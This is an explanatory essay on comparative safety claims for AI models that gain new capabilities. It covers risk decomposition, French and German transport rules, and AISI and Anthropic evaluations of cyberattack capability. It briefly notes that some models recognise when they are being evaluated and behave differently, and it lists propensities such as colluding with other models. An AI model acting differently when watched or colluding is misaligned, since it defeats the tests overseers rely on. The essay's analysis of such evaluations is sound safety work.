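# Comparative safety claims for AI models with capabilities their predecessors lacked

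## Comparative claims, absolute claims and new capabilities

A comparative safety claim is a claim that an AI system is no riskier than another named system, usually its predecessor, the developer's earlier model that is already in use and accepted. An absolute safety claim is a claim that a model's risk is below a stated level, regardless of how risky other models are. Companies that build large general-purpose AI models release new ones often, and each time they can argue that the new model is no less safe than the one before it. This argument is harder to make when the new model can do something its predecessor could not, because part of its risk then has no equivalent in the predecessor to compare it with.

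A developer can make both an absolute and a comparative safety claim about the same model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The absolute claim is that System X is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved business environments. The comparative claim, which the paper calls a "marginal" safety claim, is that System X is at least as safe as Y, the previously deployed version, on tests of misuse and consistency. Marginal risk is a broader term for the risk a model adds to what already exists, measured against any chosen baseline.

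Let R(X) be the risk of the new model, R(Y) the risk of its predecessor and T the highest tolerable risk. The absolute claim is R(X) ≤ T. The comparative claim is R(X) ≤ R(Y) or, to allow for measurement noise, R(X) − R(Y) ≤ δ, where δ is a small margin that the developer fixes before testing. The comparative claim implies the absolute claim only if R(Y) + δ ≤ T, which is an absolute judgement about the predecessor that someone must have made. The margins can also add up, so after n releases, each within δ of the last, the risk may have risen by nδ without a failed comparison. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety arguments and found that comparative claims often rely on a baseline system whose own assurance is not stated.

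### Safety cases, and where a comparison fits

Either claim can be the top-level claim of a safety case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, under which a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The practice comes from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that it emerged after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s reduced confidence in the earlier method of checking a design against a list of rules. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reader otherwise.

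The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results, audits or logs from real use. The argument links the evidence to the claim, and comparison is one type of argument. In the taxonomy that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, a comparative argument establishes that a system's behaviour is "no worse than a comparator across defined safety dimensions". A developer may instead estimate the risk and check it against a threshold, argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, or point to compliance with a recognised standard.

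In their example of a comparison with a predecessor, system X is an update of two earlier language models, Y and Z, both of which customers have used safely for over a year. X meets or exceeds the results of Y and Z on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. Therefore, X is safe too.

That "therefore" covers two inferences. The first is that Y and Z are safe, because they have been used safely for a year. The second is that X will behave in use as they did, because its benchmark results equal theirs. The second relies on what may be called the continuity argument, that a new model probably shares the good behaviour of earlier models built in a similar way. This works only if the benchmarks cover whatever X might do wrong, and tests written for Y and Z may not. Lee and colleagues concede in general terms that such reasoning is only as good as the coverage of the tests,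 and that an analogy between two systems weakens as their designs or settings diverge.

They also work through a numerical example, though it uses a pair of people as the baseline instead of an older model. Two human reviewers normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, the mixed pair was inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pair 3.0%, a difference of −0.2 percentage points, so the comparative claim holds. The researchers then add a 5% limit, which they introduce as a margin on the difference between the two pairs. That would make it the δ above, but they apply it to the mixed pair's own 2.8%, apparently without noticing that this makes the test absolute instead of comparative.

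### Why developers compare

The most obvious reason is that there is no agreed absolute measure of a general-purpose model's risk. Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative threshold, under which a model is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Showing that a model meets such a threshold is hard. If a model runs for t years without such an event, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/t, so direct observation would need some 30 million uneventful years. Developers therefore have to rely on modelling and judgement, and in 2024 AISI described researchers as disagreeing strongly about how likely severe risks are and whether particular safety methods work.

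A comparison avoids much of this. The developer runs the same tests on both models, and a test that is too harsh or too lenient is often so for both, so the difference between their results is still informative. The predecessor also has a record of use, which no unreleased model can have, and customers have had time to find faults that testers missed.

Errors do not always cancel, even when both models can do the task. Some models can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. If the new model can do this and the old one could not, the test no longer measures the same thing in both, so equal scores are weak evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one.

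### Capability, propensity, affordance and safeguard

Much of the confusion in comparisons comes from conflating capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards, which can change separately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, has separate lists for the first three. A capability is what a model can do, and the Code's list includes offensive hacking, long-range planning and operating autonomously. A propensity is what a model tends to do, such as invent facts, disregard the law or collude with other models. An affordance is what the model's setting allows it to do, through its tools, computing power, access to physical systems or loose human supervision. A safeguard is a measure that reduces the chance or size of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests,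 filtering its answers or limiting who may use it. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

The ability to write a working attack on a piece of software is a capability. A model with this capability may almost never use it unasked, which is a matter of propensity. It may also have no network connection to launch the attack, and a filter may block its answer if a user asks for an attack. A change in the model's propensity, its network access or the filter changes the risk, even though the model's score on a hacking test may stay the same.

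Some everyday words can refer to either a capability or an affordance. The European Commission counts skill in using tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. It likewise separates the ability to operate autonomously from the degree of autonomy that human overseers grant. So when a developer announces that a model is "more autonomous", the model may be better at working on its own, have more permission to do so, or both.

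### The inability argument

The simplest argument that a model is safe is the inability argument, which claims that the model cannot do the harmful thing. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer claims that its system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, breaks this claim down into red lines for particular capabilities, and supplies test results to show that the system has not crossed any of them. Because users find ways to get more out of a model after release, the sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once that margin is used up, the developer must write a new safety case.

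Companies relied on this reasoning for several years. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies implicitly treated low benchmark scores as proof of safety, since a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon. Some developers and outside groups also ran uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

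Two models are easy to compare on a given risk when neither has the ability to cause the harm. The expected harm from any one route is very roughly the chance that the model has the ability, times the chance that the model or a user uses it to cause harm, times the chance that the safeguards fail, times the size of the harm. If the ability is missing, the expected harm is zero whatever the other factors are. If neither model can guide an attack on a power grid, for example, they are equally safe in that respect, and the developer can establish this with capability tests alone, without measuring what either model is inclined to do or how well its safeguards work.

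By early 2025, developers were running out of tests that could show a model lacked dangerous capabilities. The article in Transformer gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score on such a test does not make a model dangerous, but it means developers can no longer use the test to prove that the model is harmless. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity with Astra, then still unreleased. It reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out capabilities at the highest level of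 its own scale, as an inability argument would require.

After that, a comparison has to include propensities and safeguards, and evaluators may never have had a reason to measure these in the predecessor for the harm in question.

### Three changes that go by the name "new capability"

A developer who reports a "new capability" may mean only that the model scores higher on an old task. Suppose the predecessor repaired 60 of 100 faulty programs and the new model repairs 80. Both models have a score, so the developer can compare them.

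The phrase may also mean that the model has an ability that opens a route to harm its predecessor could not follow or support. This is the strict sense, and it causes problems for comparative claims. For example, the new model might be able to find unknown flaws in a well-defended network and chain them into a working break-in, when the old one could not get past the first flaw. A risk scenario is a described route from a model's abilities and use to a harm. The scenario is matched if the predecessor already posed it and unmatched if only the new model does.

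A model can also gain new capabilities without any change to its parameters if it is given new tools. For example, a model that could already write programs might get a machine to run them on and an internet connection, which let it act where before it could only advise. The European Commission treats access to additional tools as a possible reason to revise a model's risk report. For comparisons, it considers each version of a model separately, including versions that differ in their tools, so a model could in principle fail a comparison with a version that has the same parameters but fewer tools.

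The European rules count a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one under conditions that match these three meanings fairly well. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, find no more than a negligible or harmless rise in benchmark scores, and know of no other difference, such as in affordances, that would materially raise the risk. An exit rule is a written condition under which a comparison is no longer enough and a full assessment is required.

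OpenAI draws a similar line in its framework for grading dangerous capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. The distinction matches the strict sense less closely than it appears to, because "unprecedented" means new to the world, and a pathway can be old to the world but new to a line of models. For example, human specialists have long known how to carry out certain attacks. The first model able to coach a beginner through one amplifies an existing pathway, but it also poses a scenario that its predecessor did not.

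Autonomous operation and new scientific skill both illustrate the problem. OpenAI named both in 2025 when it wrote of "systems that can do new science, and that are increasingly agentic", quoted in Axios's *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Autonomous operation here means pursuing a task for days with nobody checking each step, where the predecessor needed a person to step in after an hour or so. New scientific skill means contributing new findings, where the predecessor could help only with what was already known.

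For matched risk scenarios, the developer has results for both models and can compare them. The predecessor has no results for scenarios that require a new capability, such as a week of unsupervised work or the misuse of a discovery that only the new model could make. It did no harm in these ways because it lacked the ability, and nobody knows how it would have behaved otherwise. This leaves open what a comparative safety claim would mean for such scenarios.

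## What "no less safe" can mean when a risk has no earlier counterpart

Writing each model's total risk as a sum over risk scenarios helps to compare two models when only one of them poses a given risk. Each scenario contributes its expected harm per year, which is the number of times it is expected to happen in a year multiplied by the harm it does each time. A scenario that happens three times a year and does 2 units of harm each time contributes 6 units per year, as does one that happens once in 10,000 years and does 60,000 units.

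Let xᵢ be the expected yearly harm from the new model X in scenario i, and yᵢ the expected yearly harm from its predecessor Y in the same scenario. The difference between the two models then has two parts:

R(X) − R(Y) = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ) over matched scenarios + Σ (xⱼ − 0) over unmatched scenarios

The zero is there because Y could not cause harm by these routes. The matched part can be positive or negative, because X may be worse or better than Y on an old risk. The unmatched part cannot be negative, because neither the frequency of an event nor its harm can be below zero. It is zero if the safeguards block every new scenario completely.

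A new capability with any residual risk therefore adds to the total, so the total avoids rising only if old risks have fallen by at least as much. A scenario that Y poses and X no longer does still counts as matched, with xᵢ = 0, so old risks can fall by at most R(Y). If the new scenarios add more than R(Y), no reduction in old risks can offset them.

A new capability can also prevent harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them. If these fixes reduce the damage from attacks that Y could already assist, that reduction counts in the matched part. If they prevent harm that neither model causes, that benefit belongs in neither R(X) nor R(Y). A developer may have good reason to mention the benefit, but it is not evidence that the model is no less safe.

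### Four readings of the claim

The strictest reading is that no scenario is worse under the new model, so xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every scenario. Lee and colleagues' definition of a comparative argument comes close to this if every scenario counts as a safety dimension. For an unmatched scenario, the condition becomes xⱼ ≤ 0. Safeguards are rarely perfect, so this reading excludes almost any model with a new capability in the strict sense. A developer can soften it by allowing each scenario a small margin δ, but for an unmatched scenario δ is a ceiling on its risk.

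On the total reading, "no less safe" means that R(X) ≤ R(Y). A new scenario is acceptable if the risk from the old scenarios has fallen by at least as much as the new one adds.

On the level reading, the expected harm from each new scenario must stay below the level people accepted in the predecessor's scenarios. The argument is that if regulators and customers tolerated a scenario with an expected harm of 6 units a year, they have no reason to object to a new one with an expected harm of 3.

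On the per-task reading, "no less safe" means that the new model causes no more harm per task than its predecessor, even if it does more tasks and causes more harm overall.

An example with invented figures shows how much these readings can differ. The predecessor does 100 tasks a year and has two risk scenarios. Wrong medical advice has an expected harm of 4 units a year, and faulty code that destroys users' data has an expected harm of 6. The successor does 200 tasks a year, and its expected harm is 3 units a year for each of these scenarios. It can also break into computer networks unaided, which the predecessor could not do, and this adds a third scenario. The table gives the results when the new scenario has an expected harm of 3 units a year and when it has 9.

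| Reading | Limit set by the predecessor | New scenario of 3 | New scenario of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario is worse | 0 for the new scenario | Fails (3) | Fails (9) |
| The total is no higher | 10 | Passes (9) | Fails (15) |
| The new scenario is under the accepted level | 6 | Passes (3) | Fails (9) |
| Harm per task is no higher | 0.10 | Passes (0.045) | Passes (0.075) |

If the new scenario's harm is 3, the successor is no less safe in three senses but less safe in the fourth, so a developer who calls it no less safe and a critic who calls it less safe can both be right. If the harm is 9, total harm has risen by half, but the developer can still say that each task is safer than before.

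The per-task reading makes sense if people would have done the additional tasks anyway, in some other way that was at least as risky. If the predecessor had done all 200 tasks at its old rate of 0.10, it would have caused 20 units of harm, so 15 is an improvement. If nobody would have done the additional 100 tasks without the new model, annual harm has risen by 5 units. The developer has to know which case is closer to the truth, but safety tests do not measure what people would have done without the new model.

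An average per task can also hide harm that is concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose only 10 of the successor's 200 tasks involve network access, and all 9 units from the new scenario come from those 10. The other 190 tasks cause about 0.03 units each, while the network tasks cause 0.9 each, nine times the predecessor's rate. The developer could lower the average further by giving the model more harmless work. The length of a task may also change between models, since a week of unsupervised work and a one-hour job each count as one task.

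The level reading has a different weakness. Its result depends on how the developer divides risk into scenarios. A single scenario called "attacks on essential services", at 9 units, fails. If the developer splits it into attacks on power, water and hospitals, at 3 units each, all three pass, although the risk is the same. The level reading also doesn't limit the number of new scenarios. Ten of them at 5 units each would all pass while the total rose from 10 to 56. It is also doubtful that anyone accepted the 6 units on their own. Whoever approved the predecessor probably approved it as a whole, together with its benefits, and may have regarded its worst scenario as a regrettable exception.

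Dividing scenarios more finely can make the per-scenario reading harder to satisfy, because it can expose a small part of an old scenario that has become worse even though the scenario as a whole has improved. The total stays the same however the developer divides it, provided that each harm is counted only once. This advantage helps explain why "no less safe overall" is a natural claim to make. To support it, though, the developer must add the new scenario's risk to that of the old ones, and therefore must know roughly how large that risk is.

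### When nobody knows how large the new scenario is

Suppose the evidence shows only that the new scenario's expected harm lies somewhere between 1 and 30 units a year. The successor's total then lies between 7 and 36, against the predecessor's 10. The successor passes on the total reading if the new scenario's expected harm is 4 or less, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is. More testing on the old scenarios would not help, because even if the developer knew both of the 3s exactly, the total would still range over 29 units.

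The developer could try to get around this by assigning probabilities within the range. If every value from 1 to 30 is equally likely, the chance that the new scenario is at 4 or below is about 10%. If every doubling is equally likely instead, a common assumption when even the order of magnitude is uncertain, the chance is about 41%. Under this second assumption, the average is about 8.5, so the expected total is 14.5 and the claim fails. But if the developer lowers the bottom of the range from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the top at 30, the average falls to about 3.7 and the claim passes, even though the developer has learned nothing reassuring about the worst case.

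The level reading is also undecided, because its limit of 6 lies inside the range. So is the per-task reading, which the successor fails if the new scenario exceeds 14. Only the per-scenario reading is settled, and the successor fails it. To show that the successor passes any of the others, the developer has to show that the new scenario alone is below 4, 6 or 14, depending on the reading. Whether that is still a comparison is a question for later.

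Driverless cars show how long such uncertainty can last, even for a harm that people have counted for decades. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the death rate on US roads at about one per 74 million miles. When they wrote, driverless taxi companies each claimed perhaps one to three million miles. If we apply the 3/t bound on a yearly rate to miles instead, a company would need about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was below the US average. Software changes during those miles would make the result harder to interpret.

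Koopman and Widen add that the usual statistics assume independent accidents. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so one faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many crashes at once. A good early record is weak evidence about the risk of such an event. The same concern applies to an AI model that many customers use at the same time, and it is one reason why the ends of a range such as 1 to 30 may be far apart.

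The range applies only to a scenario that someone has described. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry safety standards focus on identified hazards and assume that a person is supervising the vehicle. Without a driver, many more things can go wrong, because the driver used to deal with whatever the designers had not foreseen. If a new AI model likewise works without the person who used to check each step, some of its unmatched scenarios may be missing from the sum. The developer would then be counting them as zero, which is the predecessor's figure.

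### The total reading in French rail and German road policy

Regulators in other fields have used something like the total reading for years. Rail engineers call the French version GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) describes it as a level of risk at least as good as that of an equivalent existing system. French legal texts use "at least equivalent" instead, abbreviated as GAME. The duty dates from a 2003 decree, according to an early guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

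Article 3 of the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) sets the current rule for trams, metros and similar systems. The overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of systems that provide comparable services or functions. Taken alone, the word "overall" would allow a builder to accept a new risk if the other risks together fell by more.

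The official guidance is much more restrictive. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) allows a builder to compensate for a structural weakness with a gain elsewhere in the structure, or with an operating measure such as stricter maintenance. But it does not allow gains on individual accidents, such as a train striking a pedestrian, to compensate for a shortfall on collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, because collective accidents are more severe and the public is particularly averse to them.

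This changes the result of the worked example. Suppose the two old scenarios each hurt one person at a time, and the new one, at 3 units a year, is a rare disaster that would hurt thousands. The total falls from 10 units to 9, so the successor passes if the risks are simply added together. Under a rule like the French one, the 4-unit reduction in individual harms could not offset the 3 units of collective harm, and the claim would fail.

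STRMTG also refuses to count the lives that a new tram line saves by taking people out of their cars. According to the guide, counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future systems, since almost any tram would look good if its assessment included the road deaths it prevented. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it credited its new model with the harm avoided when customers switched from a more dangerous product.

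Matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough. The reference system must have operated for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and the builder must take account of advances in engineering practice since it was designed. The required level of safety can therefore rise with each new system. This counteracts the drift that occurs when each AI release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last.

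If a part has no reference system and no applicable standard, the guide calls for French builders to carry out an explicit risk analysis, which must show that the system meets a safety objective fixed beforehand. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the same principle to driverless road transport and quotes a provision of the transport code that allows a specific safety study where no comparable system exists. Builders choose a method for each hazard, so they could compare a vehicle with an existing system on one hazard and conduct a separate study on another.

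GAMAB is therefore weaker support for the total reading than its name suggests. STRMTG's 2022 guide says that a purely quantitative demonstration is not appropriate for a whole transport system, because it would have to account for too many factors. French practice allows some trade-offs between known risks, but a builder cannot simply add an estimate for an unprecedented risk to the total and compare that total with the earlier system's.

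Germany's principle for driverless cars is closer to a comparison of total harm. In 2016 the federal transport ministry, then known as BMVI, appointed an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules. Under Rule 2, licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Rule 3 adds that risks that technology cannot avoid are no obstacle if the balance is fundamentally positive. The German test is slightly stricter than GAMAB, since a system exactly as harmful as human drivers would satisfy the French wording but not the German. It compares the system with people instead of an earlier machine, but the structure is the same, and it allows for harms that human drivers would not have caused.

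The same report limits what the balance can justify. Rule 2 itself puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another in an unavoidable accident, and says that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. But it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

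The commission tries to reconcile these positions with an analogy to vaccination. A compulsory vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk to everyone. Programming a car to minimise injuries could be acceptable on the same grounds if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The commission still refuses to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and it could not fully agree on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger. Rule 9 covers choices during a crash, so it does not directly settle whether a regulator may license a system that moves risk from one group to another. But the vaccination reasoning also applies to that question and offers a useful test for offsetting.

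### Whether fewer old harms can pay for a new one

In the worked example, both old scenarios hurt the model's users, who get bad advice or lose their data. The new one hurts people whose hospital or bank suffers a break-in, many of whom may never have used the model. When the new scenario is at 3 units, expected harm to users falls from 10 to 6 and expected harm to outsiders rises from 0 to 3. This is a gain of 1 on the total reading. The change fails the vaccination test, because the outsiders are worse off from the start, before anyone knows which of them will be victims.

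Koopman and Widen object to this kind of transfer on the roads. They regard a positive balance of risks as necessary but insufficient, and imagine a fleet of automated cars that halves total deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote a more ordinary case from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, but Goodall doubts that it would be acceptable. According to Koopman and Widen, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, went further and recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total harm falls.

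Defenders of net figures have a serious reply. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that automated cars should go into use as soon as they reduce deaths overall, even by 10%, rather than wait until they are nearly perfect. If a regulator refuses Goodall's cars in order to protect 100 pedestrians, 1,000 car occupants die who would otherwise have lived. Their deaths are more familiar because the old system causes them, but they are no less bad than the pedestrians' deaths would have been. In the worked example, keeping the predecessor spares outsiders 3 units of harm, but users suffer 4 units that the new model would have prevented.

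This argument is strongest when the same people bear the old and the new risks. A defender could add that many of the hospital's patients probably also use the model and benefit from its better advice. If so, some of them may face less total risk than before. But the developer would have to show this, and the benefit would not offset the new risk for patients who do not use the model.

The reply also depends on the old system and the new one being the only options. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a safety feature hides the harm done by another feature. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the automated driver makes the car more dangerous, though still safer than the average. Koopman and Widen cite Goodall's analysis of an early automation feature, in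 which the estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off.

The same can happen with an AI model. If the successor's lower figures for bad advice and faulty code come from better safeguards, the developer could perhaps have released those safeguards without the ability to break into networks. The total would then have been 6 instead of 9. The new capability appears to add nothing to the total when the successor is compared with its predecessor, but it adds 3 units a year compared with this alternative. A developer may still argue that the capability's benefits justify this increase, but the comparison with the predecessor is not evidence for that.

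Regulators do not always accept net figures. In slides, Koopman (2024) asks whether safety is just a matter of minimising the sum of risks, and points to recalls that responded to patterns of losses, such as a US recall of Tesla cars associated with 956 crashes and 29 deaths, many of them in recognisable types of avoidable accident. A pattern suggests a defect that the manufacturer could correct, so a favourable average does little to justify leaving it in place. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* therefore treats avoiding an increase in net harm as only the minimum, and warns that a later software update may undo a net safety benefit.

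Offsetting is even harder when the developer knows much less about the new harm than about the old ones. The developer may have measured the 4-unit reduction in old harms over thousands of tests, while the new harm could be anywhere from 1 to 30 units. In principle, an expected value already accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over the range, and ignoring a well-established reduction is also a gamble. But the average depends heavily on the assumed probabilities, as the earlier calculation showed. For very rare disasters, there may be almost no evidence for those probabilities, and Koopman's slides put three question marks in place of the product of a near-zero probability and a catastrophic harm.

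The developer could release the model and narrow the range by observing the results. But if the new harm is near 30, the people exposed during that period will have borne it so that later users could have a safer model. Koopman and Widen count this too as a transfer of risk, from future road users to present ones, and consider it ethically controversial even when the technology eventually delivers the promised improvement.

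## How to tell that a capability is new

Evaluators have to decide which scenarios are unmatched before they can add up the matched and unmatched ones. They usually rely on test scores, which can rise gradually while the outcomes that matter change abruptly.

A simulated attack on a company's network shows why it can be hard to tell whether a capability is new. AISI built a practice network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from the same developer, Anthropic, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

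### Smooth scores and abrupt outcomes

The average number of completed steps rose by just over a third, while the completion rate went from zero to 30%. A simple calculation shows how the same improvement can produce both changes. Suppose an AI model succeeds at every step with the same probability p, and an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then p³², and the average number of completed steps is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). An average of 16 steps implies that p is about 0.953, and an average of 22 implies about 0.976. This small gain per step raises the predicted chance of finishing from about 22% to about 46%.

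Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model may run out of computing budget instead of failing, so these figures are only an illustration. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, perhaps because some late steps are especially hard.

The small number of attempts also matters. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. If the two models were equally able and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The case became much stronger in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. By the same calculation, equally able models would produce a split that favourable to Mythos Preview only about once in 185 times.

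Anthropic found an even larger jump in a test with the Firefox web browser. The company gave its models a set of known flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed, and asked them to turn these into working attacks on a version of the browser without some of its usual defences. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of Anthropic's published results, reports that Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in 0.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.4%, a 90-fold increase. If partial successes are included, the rates are 15.2% and 84.0%, an increase of less than sixfold.

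Nearly all the full successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell to 4.4%, according to *Section 3* of the same transcription, but it still made at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts. Opus 4.6 made at least partial progress in 7.6%. Mythos Preview was clearly better in both versions of the test, but the size of the increase in full successes depended heavily on those two flaws.

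Whether any of this is a new capability in the strict sense depends on what "could not" means. Opus 4.6 occasionally produced a working browser attack, so the scenario is arguably matched. But at a success rate of 0.8%, an attacker needs about 125 attempts per success, compared with one or two at 72.4%. The attacker can keep trying with the older model if attempts take few resources and failures do no harm, but that model is almost useless if every failure risks discovery. The developer therefore has to decide before testing how often a model must succeed, and with what resources and risk, for the route to count as open.

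Whether a scenario is matched also depends on how it is worded. A skilled attacker could already have used Opus 4.6 for the first half of the network attack and completed the rest by hand, so "a model assists an expert" is matched. A beginner could not have completed the rest, so "a model carries out the whole attack for a beginner" is probably unmatched.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

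*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these abrupt gains came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, performance often improved smoothly as models grew.

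The network attack fits this explanation fairly well. Completion is an all-or-nothing score, while the number of steps measures partial progress. Someone who knew that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps could reasonably have expected a model to complete the attack before long.

Smooth measures are easier to extrapolate than abrupt ones, but the extrapolations can still be badly wrong. Progress on smoother measures also sped up in 2025 and 2026. AISI tracks models' time horizon, the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its security tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

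Whether a capability emerged suddenly or gradually matters to a comparative safety claim mainly because it affects how much warning there is. Harm is often all-or-nothing, since an attacker either takes over a network or does not. If the new model can complete an attack that its predecessor could not, that scenario has no match in the predecessor, even if the capability improved gradually.

### Capability thresholds

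Developers use written triggers to decide when a model needs a closer look. The most familiar is the capability threshold, which describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has four. One concerns models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

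A capability threshold is defined without reference to a predecessor. A new model may cross it after a tiny improvement, or gain a dangerous ability while remaining below it. If the predecessor has already crossed it, the successor may provide another route to harm without crossing another threshold. Thresholds are useful for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but not for sorting scenarios into matched and unmatched ones.

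It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When developers release a major model, they publish a system card that describes its abilities and the safety tests they ran. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, recent models do too well on the company's automated research tasks for the results to support an inability argument. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on its experience using the model. In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

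The thresholds also change. The threshold Anthropic had in force in April covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups to make new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic conceded that this wording, read literally, described many existing models, because they make people more productive in general. It revised the threshold in May, according to its record of changes to the policy. The revision probably reflects the danger better, but it means two models assessed a few months apart may have faced different tests.

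### Jumps on a combined index

A developer can also look for a sudden rise across many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts test-takers' ability and question difficulty on the same scale. In a common form, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how steeply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty would score 50%.

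Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting one line to its earlier leading models and another to its later ones, then dividing the second slope by the first. With Mythos Preview included, progress in the later period was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as in the earlier one, depending on where the company split the two periods. The uncertainty is large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure this model precisely. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model's strengths more or less prominent.

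An index like this can show a developer that something has changed, but not what. A model's score might rise sharply because the model has become better at harmless work. If it acquired a dangerous skill that only two of the several hundred benchmarks test, its score would barely move. A developer still has to examine the model's particular abilities and connect them to risk scenarios.

### Anthropic's "significantly more capable" clause

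Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, includes a trigger that specifies which models to compare. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If, between reports, it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the model's capabilities and propensities change the earlier analysis.

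A second clause covers models that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company determines that such a model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a similar discussion within 30 days. The clause applies only to risks related to the policy's capability thresholds.

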